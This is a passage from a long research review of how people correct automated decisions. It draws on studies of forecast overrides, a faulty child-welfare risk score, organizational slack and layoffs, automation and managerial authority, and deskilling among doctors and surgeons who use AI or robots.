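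Profits depended heavily on which products the merchants adjusted. The 10% of products with the highest margins produced 66% of the total gain, while merchants lowered profits on some low-margin products. Kesavan and colleagues attribute such differences partly to motivation, since merchants have more reason to study a product that earns a lot. A firm that asked its merchants to review only new and high-margin products would probably keep most of the gain and save the merchants much of their time.

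Results from other companies are also mixed. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when they were large. Perhaps people more often make large cuts in response to definite news, such as the loss of a customer, and may raise forecasts mostly out of hope.

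### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

The hiring test and the retail software were working as intended when people overruled them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault gave child-welfare staff wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what the staff did in this unplanned experiment.

The staff answered calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decided whether to open an investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from government records. The score estimated how likely the children were to enter care or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of entering care was high enough, the system labeled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

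For some families, database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could treat a family with previous child-welfare involvement as if it had none. Staff knew what the caller had told them and could look up the correct records themselves, both of which the faulty score left out. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those where the score was too low and about 30% of the others. An automatic rule based on the displayed score would have treated all these cases alike. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

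Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those where the label was wrong. They therefore departed from the label more often when it was wrong, but still followed most of the wrong labels. They showed little sign of noticing overestimates below the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as correct, which is mostly reasonable but may slightly overstate how well the staff performed. Records change as a case develops, and someone may later identify a different adult as the suspected abuser, so a few differences between the scores may reflect facts that emerged after the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected this to matter much less than the false zeros.

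This is good evidence that people corrected individual decisions, but it doesn't show that they corrected the system. The county had been using the tool for some time before anyone discovered the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't credit the discovery to the overrides. They note that staff saw only a score and might have caught the fault if they had also seen the inputs behind it. A worker who overrides a low score for one family has no obvious reason to suspect the database, but someone who reviewed a month of overrides might have noticed that staff kept overriding low scores for families with long records.

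The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterward would do as well. The score does seem to have helped the experienced staff. After the county introduced it, the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%, although this before-and-after comparison had no control group.

### Where people add something

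These results suggest, though nobody has yet tested this directly, that machines do best where errors happen often enough to be counted, have an agreed definition and come to light fairly soon, as is mostly true of established car parts. People seem to add most when the system itself has failed or a case lies outside its data, as with the growing products and the faulty risk scores.

Some of the evidence fits this pattern less well. Screening finds only about six breast cancers per thousand women, so "often enough" has to refer to the whole program, not to what one radiologist sees in a morning. The hiring managers' exceptions turned out badly even though interviews gave them information that wasn't in the test's data, so having information the machine lacks is evidently not enough.

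The child-welfare staff had better evidence about what the score was meant to estimate, and experience interpreting it. The managers had impressions from interviews, which may have had little to do with how long someone would stay in a call-center job. This fits the earlier point that a second checker is most useful when it has different evidence, but the evidence also has to be relevant.

Companies could test the pattern with records they may already keep. A firm could note whether each overridden case resembled the cases used to build the system, then follow the machine anyway in a random share of them, as the car-parts retailer did. The pattern predicts that overrides will pay mainly on unfamiliar cases. It would be wrong if they paid just as well on familiar ones, or if the machine also won on the unfamiliar ones. (A child-welfare agency couldn't ethically run this test on live calls,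 which is why the accidental fault is so informative.)

Newer AI may be able to correct some errors that previously required human staff. A system that reads the case notes and listens to the call would have much of the information that the Allegheny staff used to correct the score. If a database suddenly returned zeros, the system could also question them, provided it had access to an independent source. But none of these studies shows how reliably a current system would notice such a fault in live use.

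### Failures that averages miss

A field study can measure only the errors that somebody eventually discovers. This differs a lot between the settings.

| Decision | How an error comes to light | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a mammogram | A later cancer diagnosis | A cancer that the next screening finds anyway |
| Hiring an applicant | The worker leaves early | How a rejected applicant would have done |
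| Removing a car part from a store | Sales in stores that kept it | Customers who stop coming |
| Declining to investigate a family | Another call about the same child | Harm that nobody reports |

Automated systems can also make rare errors that affect thousands of cases at once. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01 each. The £0.01 prices cost small vendors up to £100,000. A shop assistant would have noticed these errors, but the algorithms were running without supervision.

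A trial could easily miss such a failure. Suppose software saves a firm $10 on each of 100,000 cases a year, or $1 million, but has a 10% chance each year of a breakdown that costs $20 million, an average of $2 million a year. The firm loses $1 million a year on average by using it. But in a 20-month trial, about as long as the Swedish one, there is an 84% chance that no breakdown would occur and the software would look like a clear success.

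Adding more cases to the trial does little to show whether the software will break down. If the same fault would affect every case at once, 100,000 decisions by one version in one period are closer to a single observation of whether that version breaks down. The firm would have to run the trial for longer, over more versions, or under conditions chosen to make the software fail.

Field experiments are also poor at measuring the rare disasters that people cause. A merchant who takes bribes from a supplier may go undetected for longer than any trial lasts. Automation would have the benefit of removing that merchant's power to override decisions, but the profit figures don't include it.

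How much a rare software failure disrupts screening depends partly on who is available to take over. In the Swedish trial, the software failed to analyze 342 examinations, so two radiologists read them, as in standard screening. The clinics could manage this easily because half the women in the trial were getting that reading anyway. If the software stopped working for a week, a clinic staffed only for AI-supported screening would need about 80% more readings that week, at the rates in the trial.

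## Company data on slack, layoffs and layers of management

Organizational slack is capacity that an organization doesn't need in normal operation. For example, a clinic that can cope for a week without its screening software has to employ more radiologists than it needs when the software works. Their spare hours look like waste until the software fails. If automation makes organizations worse at correcting errors partly by removing slack, companies with less slack should make more mistakes or take longer to fix them. Researchers have compared many companies by slack, but nearly always to explain innovation or profit. Most studies that count errors come from hospitals, nursing homes and factories.

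### How researchers measure slack

McDonald (2012), in *Informal Slack in Organisations*, describes a common way of classifying slack by how quickly a company could use it. Available slack is uncommitted, like spare cash. Recoverable slack is built into the organization, like an overstaffed head office, and a company can free it with some effort. Potential slack is what the company could still get from outside, for example by borrowing. Researchers usually estimate all three from published accounts, using ratios such as overhead to sales or debt to equity.

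These ratios are easy to calculate, but they can be misleading. Lewis (2013), in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack*, objects that many studies count all of a company's cash as slack, although cash reserved for a planned expense isn't spare. A more serious problem here is that a company with billions in the bank can still have a payments office where nobody has time to check with the warehouse.

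Researchers can instead ask managers about slack. In the best-known study of this kind, Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati asked how much a department's output would fall over the next year if it lost 10% of its staff's time to unrelated work, or 10% of its budget. A department whose output would barely fall has a lot of slack.

This survey measure is closer to daily work, but it can count error detection as slack. Suppose a manager spends an hour a day following up odd invoices. If the office would pay as many invoices without that hour, an honest answer to the survey would count it as slack.

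### Buffer or waste?

One theory holds that slack is a buffer, which absorbs shocks and pays for searches with uncertain results. strategy+business' *Cut Your Company’s Fat but Keep Some Slack* compares it to the gaps between cars. When a road is 85% full, one driver who brakes can hold up everyone behind. A standard formula from queueing theory gives a similar result for an office where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If a reviewer is busy for a share u of the day, then:

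average wait = u / (1 − u) × average time per case

If a case takes ten minutes to review on average, it waits about ten minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 57 minutes when the reviewer is busy 85% of the time, and more than three hours at 95%. Cutting a firm's last few idle hours may therefore cause long delays whenever something unusual happens.

The rival theory is that slack is waste, because managers with money to spare watch it less closely and approve pet projects that benefit themselves or their departments.

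Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, tried to reconcile the two theories. They argued that slack leads to more experiments but weakens discipline over them, so that departments with a great deal of slack keep funding projects they should stop. Innovation should therefore first rise with slack and then fall. Their data from 264 departments of two multinational corporations fitted this inverted U.

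In a toy model of the inverted U, slack, s, runs from 0 to 1, the number of experiments rises in proportion to s, and the share worth doing falls as 1 − s. Useful innovation is then s(1 − s), which is 0.16 at s = 0.2, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.16 again at 0.8. Cutting slack from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore raises useful innovation, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it by the same amount. So even if the inverted U is right, a firm can't use it to predict how automation and layoffs will affect innovation unless it knows how much slack it had to begin with.

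Lewis reports that the evidence for harm at high levels of financial slack relies on a few outliers, so the benefits might level off rather than fall. Two corporations are also a small sample for a general law.

The results for profit are even less consistent. In *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, Carnes, Xu and colleagues (2019) note that a 1991 meta-analysis found a generally positive link between slack and innovation, and a 2004 one found the same for company performance, but later studies conflict. Their own meta-analysis suggests that slack helps partly by letting firms compete more aggressively and in more varied ways. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies, found a U-shaped relationship, with the worst performance at middling levels of slack. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack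 and firm performance* also found curves among US firms, but most of the turning points lay outside the range of the data, so within that range performance mostly just rose or fell as slack increased, depending on the kind of slack.

None of these studies measured error detection, and profit is a poor substitute for it. A company that overcharges its customers by mistake earns more until someone notices. Profit also affects slack, since successful companies accumulate cash. Most of the research compares companies at one point in time, as *Dynamic resource management and slack resources* points out, so it is hard to tell whether the slack or the profit came first.

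### Staffing, turnover and missed work

*Association of Work Environment With Missed and Rushed Care Tasks* (Song, Hoben and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to measuring errors. It reports a survey of 4,016 care aides in 93 nursing homes in western Canada. On their last shift, 57% of the aides had left at least one task undone. The aides also rated their unit's slack on a five-point scale. The odds that an aide had missed nothing were 1.65 times as high for each extra point of slack in staffing, and 2.03 times as high for each extra point of slack in time. Starting from the sample's average of 43%, an extra point of slack in time would raise the share of aides who missed nothing to about 60%.

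This probably overstates the benefit of slack. The interviewers asked whether aides had left tasks undone *because they did not have enough time*, so the wording of the question creates part of the link. The aides also supplied the answers for both measures.

Under pressure, people may first drop the unrecorded work that reveals problems. Some 37% of the aides had skipped taking residents for a walk and 33% had skipped talking with them, but only 5% had failed to dress someone, which everyone would notice. Nobody records a missed conversation, though aides often learn through conversation that a resident is in pain or has stopped eating.

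In the survey, aides on units with a more supportive culture were *more* likely to report a missed task, perhaps because they felt safer admitting it. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson similarly found that better-led hospital nursing teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors. If a company's recorded errors fall after a layoff, it should therefore check whether fewer people are willing to report them.

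Deaths are harder to leave out of the records, and a 2002 study by Linda Aiken and colleagues counted them among about 232,000 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a patient would die within 30 days, and 7% higher odds of death among patients with complications. The second figure bears directly on error correction because a nurse has to notice that a patient is deteriorating before anyone can help. Better-staffed hospitals may have had other advantages, although the researchers adjusted for several.

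The most convincing study design comes from manufacturing. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) traced nearly 50 million mobile devices to the line and week of their assembly, then followed repairs and replacements over four years. Each extra percentage point in a line's weekly quit rate was associated with 0.74–0.79% more failures. Devices made in the weeks just after payday, when many workers quit, failed about 10% more often than devices made just before. That pattern follows the pay calendar, so a hard-to-build model or a badly run factory can't easily explain it.

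These defects had also passed the factory's own inspections. Moon and colleagues suggest that some faults emerge only after repeated use, so a manager looking at the inspection results would have seen little wrong. Turnover did harm here because assembling a phone depends on doing a known task well, whereas it helped in March's simulation because recruits brought in new beliefs. A firm can easily need both stable staff and new ideas.

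Layoffs differ from resignations because a company plans them and can choose whom to keep. Much of the argument that layoffs hurt error correction is still theoretical. McDonald cites researchers who argue that downsizing improves short-term efficiency but makes organizations less adaptable. One mechanism is the loss of working relationships. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs and forty form 780, so a firm that lays off a random fifth of its staff loses about 36% of the pairs who used to consult each other. It loses more if it lays off the people who connected departments, who are often middle managers. The remaining staff can form new relationships, though, and this calculation doesn't show how many errors go unnoticed in the meantime.

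More staff isn't always better either. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* warns that workers can become complacent when they trust extra safety barriers too much. *Cut them some slack*, which covers Dutch hospitals from 2017 to 2021, found that staff turnover was lowest at intermediate staffing levels. But hospitals with larger financial reserves saw a smaller rise in staff absence during COVID-19, as the buffer theory predicts.

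### Jobs cut for AI, then restored

Several surveys suggest that companies have cut jobs for AI and then regretted it. The most detailed is Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), which covers 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. More than three quarters said their organization had laid people off because of AI or similar technology. Only 21% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, while 66% said it had replaced some of them successfully. A third reported a loss of critical skills, and 55% found that the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected.

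About 33% of the companies had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and 36% had refilled more than half. Around half of the respondents said the hiring happened within six months.

In the Careerminds report, rehiring cost more than the layoffs had saved at 31% of organizations, while 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead. These figures contradict the report's claim that layoffs cost more than they saved at 75% of organizations. "Nine in ten would rethink" is also an exaggeration, because most of those respondents would make only selective changes. Careerminds sells services to companies planning layoffs, including software that it recommends at the end of the report.

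Reversals are common in other surveys too. In a Robert Half survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers, described in HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, 34% of employers that had cut jobs during early AI adoption had since restored the same or similar positions. Robert Half is a recruitment company, so it too has an interest in the subject. Recruiting News Network's *55 percent of leaders regret ai layoffs* takes its headline figure from a survey by the research firm Forrester. None of the three gives a rehiring rate for ordinary layoffs, and firms also rehire after recessions, so it's hard to say whether AI layoffs are reversed unusually often.

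Rehiring is evidence on both sides of this question. These firms lost something they turned out to need, but they also noticed their mistake and reversed it, often within months, which is decent error correction. They may not correct less visible losses as well, because a surge of customer complaints is much easier to notice than a fraudulent invoice that nobody questions.

A company that wants to go back from AI to human staff also needs skilled people to hire. The consultant Eric Brown, in *What You Lose in the Tunnel* (2026), compares AI with the outsourcing of computer departments. Companies that regretted outsourcing could buy the expertise back because the contractor's staff had kept doing the work. Brown argues that if machines do the work across a whole industry, there may eventually be nobody with the expertise left to hire.

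### Did AI cause the layoffs?

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, attributes only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. This is compatible with three quarters of Careerminds' respondents blaming AI and similar technology, because Careerminds counted organizations that had made at least one such layoff, while Gartner counted layoffs, and only those where the productivity gain had already occurred. A company that lays off a hundred people because it expects AI to do their jobs next year would count in the Careerminds figure but not in Gartner's. Gartner's figure predates the current generation of models and is probably too low for late 2026.

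In Careerminds' *Workforce resilience in the AI era*, 57% of HR leaders thought layoffs were likely in the next 12 months. Of that group, 47% named AI as the main factor, which is about 27% of all the HR leaders surveyed.

Layoffs can increase errors even when AI plays no part. Suppose a retailer's sales fall, so it lays off a tenth of its staff and announces an AI program to reassure investors. If billing errors then double, the software might be responsible, but so might overwork, low morale or the departure of the one person who understood the discount rules. Better-run companies may also automate earlier and keep better records, which would make them appear to have more errors because they find more of them.

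A company with many offices could separate these effects by introducing the software at different times in different offices, and by cutting staff in only some of the offices that get it. The same auditors would check a random sample of decisions from every office. Offices that got the software and kept their staff would show the effect of automation, and those that also lost staff would show what the layoffs added. None of the surveys above used a design similar to this.

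### Fewer layers of managers

Delayering means removing levels of management so that each remaining manager supervises more people or systems. In Gallup's surveys of US workers, managers had an average of about 11 direct reports in 2024 and about 12 in 2025. This increase is consistent with delayering but doesn't show that AI caused it. In the Careerminds survey, 31.5% of respondents said that AI layoffs affected entry-level roles the most, and 15.6% named mid-level staff, not all of whom are managers. Middle managers are therefore probably not the group most affected by AI layoffs so far.

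Banerjee and colleagues show that AI can make a flatter hierarchy cheaper, provided the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs. A firm with 1,000 workers under three layers of managers, and ten people reporting to each manager, has 111 managers. If it removes a layer, it needs only about 33, but each has about 32 direct reports. A manager who spends 16 hours a week on direct reports can give each person 96 minutes if there are ten of them, but only 30 minutes if there are 32. Even if AI took over the manager's other work, leaving all 40 hours of the week for the 32 direct reports, each would get only 75 minutes.

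Some of those people may need less attention once they have AI to answer routine questions. But the model by Banerjee and colleagues doesn't describe how unusual problems reach senior managers, so its savings leave out the warnings that a missing layer of managers would have passed on.

### Does automation move authority upward?

A firm can take decisions away from middle managers without dismissing any of them. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2019), in *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, model this using the example of a carmaker with an established gasoline division and a newer electric one. Someone has to decide how far to favor electric cars. The executive cares about total profit but doesn't know how much the market has changed. The manager of the electric division knows, but values a dollar of the gasoline division's profit at α dollars, where α is less than 1.

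The change in the market, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the decision is a number, d. The gasoline division does best when d is 0, and the electric division when d equals θ. Each division's chance of high productivity is 1 minus the square of the distance between d and its ideal decision. The firm can also automate some amount of tasks, ζ, where ζ = 1 would cover a whole division. An automated task produces the same output however well the division is doing.

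An executive who decides alone should automate the electric division, because a poor guess about the market then costs less. An executive who delegates should automate the gasoline division to protect it from the manager's bias. Delegating is more profitable when ζ is below 3 − 1/α.

The table uses the model's formulas with α = 0.4. Losses are relative to the case where both divisions have high productivity. The unit is one unautomated division's gain from high productivity. "Response" is the fraction of the market change that the decision follows.

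| Automation, ζ | Loss if manager decides | Loss if executive decides | Manager's response | Executive's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.0590 | 0.0583 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

Once ζ passes 0.5, the executive takes the decision back from the manager, even though the firm has automated only lower-level tasks, and the firm's response falls from 0.83 to 0.33. The executive responds only to the average change in the market, so he or she makes the same decision whether demand for electric cars has soared or barely moved. Dogan and colleagues call centralized firms "stale" and decentralized ones "agile", and automation widens the gap between them.

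In the formula, automation moves authority upward only when α is at least one third but less than one half, meaning that the manager cares somewhat, but not very much, about the rest of the firm. Below that range the executive always decides, and above it the manager always does.

Becoming stale also isn't a mistake in this model, because losses fall as automation increases. This result depends on the assumption that automated tasks are protected from bad decisions. A real automated line could keep building gasoline cars with perfect consistency after customers had stopped buying them. If automation makes production steadier but not sales, the firm has much less reason to centralize.

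In an extension of the model, the manager can report to the executive before the decision. More automation makes these reports less informative because the two then disagree more about what the firm should do. This resembles the doctored reports that Argyris described, but here both sides behave rationally.

The same model also supports the opposing case. If AI could tell the executive everything the manager knows, the expected loss with no tasks automated would be 0.167, lower than with either arrangement in the table's first row, and the decision would respond to the actual market. An AI that reads every sales report and customer complaint might give senior managers much of that knowledge. They could spot a problem that appears in six regions at once, which no regional manager would see, and they would no longer depend on subordinates who prefer to hide bad news.

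However, the executive's new authority may be partly an illusion. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If a system chooses which three options the executive sees, it may have much of the real authority, even though the executive signs the decision. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) adds that delegating to managers is valuable mainly because they can adapt to unexpected events, and becomes less valuable once a decision is computable. But a firm may not know that a decision has stopped being computable until something unexpected happens.

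### What happens to the time saved

AI could also create slack if a firm keeps its staff after automating. The layoff surveys can't show how often this happens because they leave out firms that automated without dismissing anyone.

Spare time doesn't automatically go to finding errors or questioning the rules. McDonald interviewed about 30 people at six British companies and asked what they would do first to encourage innovation. By far the most common answer was more time, and interviewees often meant time with no required output. One drinks company had appointed a full-time innovation manager to think about the future. One and two years later, this manager was still trying to hand over duties from the previous job because the company was short of staff.

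In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Goldfarb, Agrawal and colleagues used college vacations to study what people do with free time. They examined 165,410 projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter and found that people near colleges launched more projects during breaks, with the largest increases among very good and very bad projects. This fits both theories of slack, since people with time to spare pursued both better and worse ideas. The result may not apply to employees, because a manager can fill their free time with more routine work, while students on vacation choose their own projects.

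In surveys of Danish workers from 2023 and 2024 by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour a week, and most said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. Today's AI agents presumably save far more. The surveys don't show whether those other tasks included checking for errors. A firm could find out by comparing how many cases its staff reopened each month before and after they got the software.

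## Evidence on tacit knowledge and loss of skill

People acquire judgment by doing the work. When software takes over the work, the staff who stay to supervise it get less practice and gradually lose the judgment that supervision requires. A firm may therefore keep its staff and give them time to check the software, but find after some years that they no longer know how. Juniors also stop handling the easy cases on which their seniors learned, so nobody is ready to take over when the seniors retire.

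Bainbridge (1983) set out most of this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about automatic controllers in industrial plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators get the tasks the engineers couldn't automate. In practice, they monitor the automatic system and take over when it isn't working.

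Bainbridge thought that automation makes it harder for operators to take over a process when they need to. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to be called in when the process is already behaving strangely and needs unusual actions. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm may not have time for that.

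People also struggle to monitor a display where little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch on one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Similarly, payments software that corrects small mismatches without reporting them could hide a gradual rise in one supplier's bills.

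Bainbridge also called it an "impossible task" for a person to check a computer that the firm installed because it decides better than people do. That seems too pessimistic, because a less accurate checker can still catch errors if it misses different cases than the computer does, as the arithmetic on pairs of checkers showed.

Operators come to understand a process by using their knowledge and seeing the results, and they forget most of what they learn only in a classroom. The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. One remedy was to give operators manual control for a short period in each shift. Toyota has since returned some automated work to people, partly for this kind of reason. Another remedy was practice on a simulator,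 although this cannot cover faults that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's experiments and contains no new data. Some of it concerns fast physical control, which a benefits caseworker doesn't need. Evidence on whether people who work with AI lose their judgment in the same way has to come from newer studies.

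### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspected polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

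Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterward, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

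Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, and three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Patients would suffer either way, but attention might return within days of switching the AI off for good, while a lost skill would need retraining.

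The fall may also have had other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. This difference could be due to chance, but one would expect the AI to raise the rate if it worked. Something other than a loss of unaided skill may therefore have lowered detection in all the examinations, although doctors could also have become less attentive when using the AI.

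The centres also differed a lot. The "after" figures here come from subtracting the published counts.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination didn't fall, though few were found in either period.

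### Attempts to find the same loss elsewhere

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

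| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors did better than before and three did worse.

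This result weakens the case for lasting skill loss but doesn't rule out such a loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, so the Norwegian measure could have missed a similar decline if the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations, on average, about 17 months after their first. They would normally have improved in that time, so a flat result might conceal some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

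Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The decline may therefore be real but temporary. A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, complicates this explanation. It analyzed 4,712 patients at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors there moved between aided and unaided work for three years, much like the Polish doctors, yet their unaided detection didn't decline. However, other improvements over those three years could have hidden a loss.

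*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after exposure to AI. AI may make experienced doctors less attentive when they work without it, but nobody has shown that they lose the underlying ability.

### Skills that never form

The Polish and Japanese studies covered doctors who could already do the work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, where people lose an ability they already have, from "never-skilling", where beginners don't learn it because the AI does the thinking that would have taught them. Organizations may find never-skilling harder to notice, because a junior's performance never drops.

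Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, using an investment game with 291 people. In each round, players saw forecasts from four "experts", whose reliability followed a hidden but learnable pattern. They chose a risky or a safe investment, then found out whether they had chosen well. About half the players, picked at random, also saw the prediction of a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. After 30 decisions the model disappeared without warning, and everyone made 30 more decisions.

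| Share of best choices | First 30 decisions | Last 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model at first, then removed | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The players who never had the model improved with practice. Those who lost it did little better than the other group had at the start, as if they had learned almost nothing from 30 rounds of feedback. The players who had trusted the model most blindly had the largest drop.

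The model was still worth having, because it raised performance by 11.5 percentage points while it worked and lowered it by 3.2 points afterward. If all mistakes cost the same and these rates held, a firm would be better off with the model unless it was unavailable for more than three quarters of decisions. That could change if mistakes during a breakdown are much more expensive, which Bauer and colleagues consider likely in work such as detecting money laundering.

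Bauer and colleagues also connect lost learning to adaptive capacity. A model trained on past data can stop working when conditions change, and until someone retrains it, the firm needs people who can make the decisions themselves and so produce new data. The experiment didn't test this, because the hidden pattern stayed the same after the model disappeared. They cite a workplace case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which accountants at an IT services company lost knowledge while software handled their fixed-asset accounts. The loss became apparent only when the accountants could no longer use the software. Bauer and colleagues also cite research on business software in Egypt that found no deskilling.

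AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with polyp-detecting AI later performed better on quality measures, though the study covered only six endoscopists. The effect on learning may depend on the kind of help AI gives. A box on the screen shows trainees where to look, and they then see the polyp themselves. The model in the investment game gave an answer without reasons, so a player could follow it without looking at the experts' forecasts.

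### Trainees who watch instead of operating

A junior in a hospital or a bank may get little practice because the senior no longer needs an assistant. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, spent two years observing how surgeons learn to operate with robots. His *Shadow Learning* (2018) combines fieldwork at five sites with interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

Open surgery takes at least four hands, so a trainee has to take part. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can do the whole operation from a console. Beane's *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), written for managers, reports that a senior trainee rarely operates for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic procedure. The surgeon knows that the trainee needs practice but would be slower and make more mistakes. Beane told Axios' *AI unready* (2019) that trainees get 10 to 20 times less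 practice in robotic surgery, and that most finish their training licensed to use the robot without having learned how.

A minority did become competent, mostly by bending the rules. They specialized in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed with recordings and looked for chances to operate with little supervision. Some chose departments whose senior surgeons were less skilled with the robot and so less able to notice a trainee's mistakes. Some of the hospitals' new experts therefore gained their skill in conditions where their errors were less likely to be noticed.

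Beane's fieldwork on robotic surgery shows how a firm can stop training people without deciding to, because each senior surgeon has a good reason to do today's operation alone. The surgical robot doesn't make decisions, so this isn't direct evidence about AI, and Beane didn't measure whether patients fared worse.

Beane also describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank that used algorithms to help value companies. Junior analysts collected the raw reports and senior partners interpreted them, which was efficient but taught the juniors little. One group instead had juniors and partners work through the valuations together. They discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Involving the juniors also slowed the work and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. This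 is a single example, but a rare one in which the same work trained juniors and revealed a fault in the software.

### Two theories about managers and firms

Most managers have no measurable detection rate. A 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, summarized by the University of Bath, is about the practical wisdom managers gain from experience, reflection and contact with people. Dirk Lindebaum wrote it with three colleagues, including Natarajan Balasubramanian, whose earlier argument about learning myopia left out generative AI. The article is theoretical and doesn't measure any loss of this wisdom.

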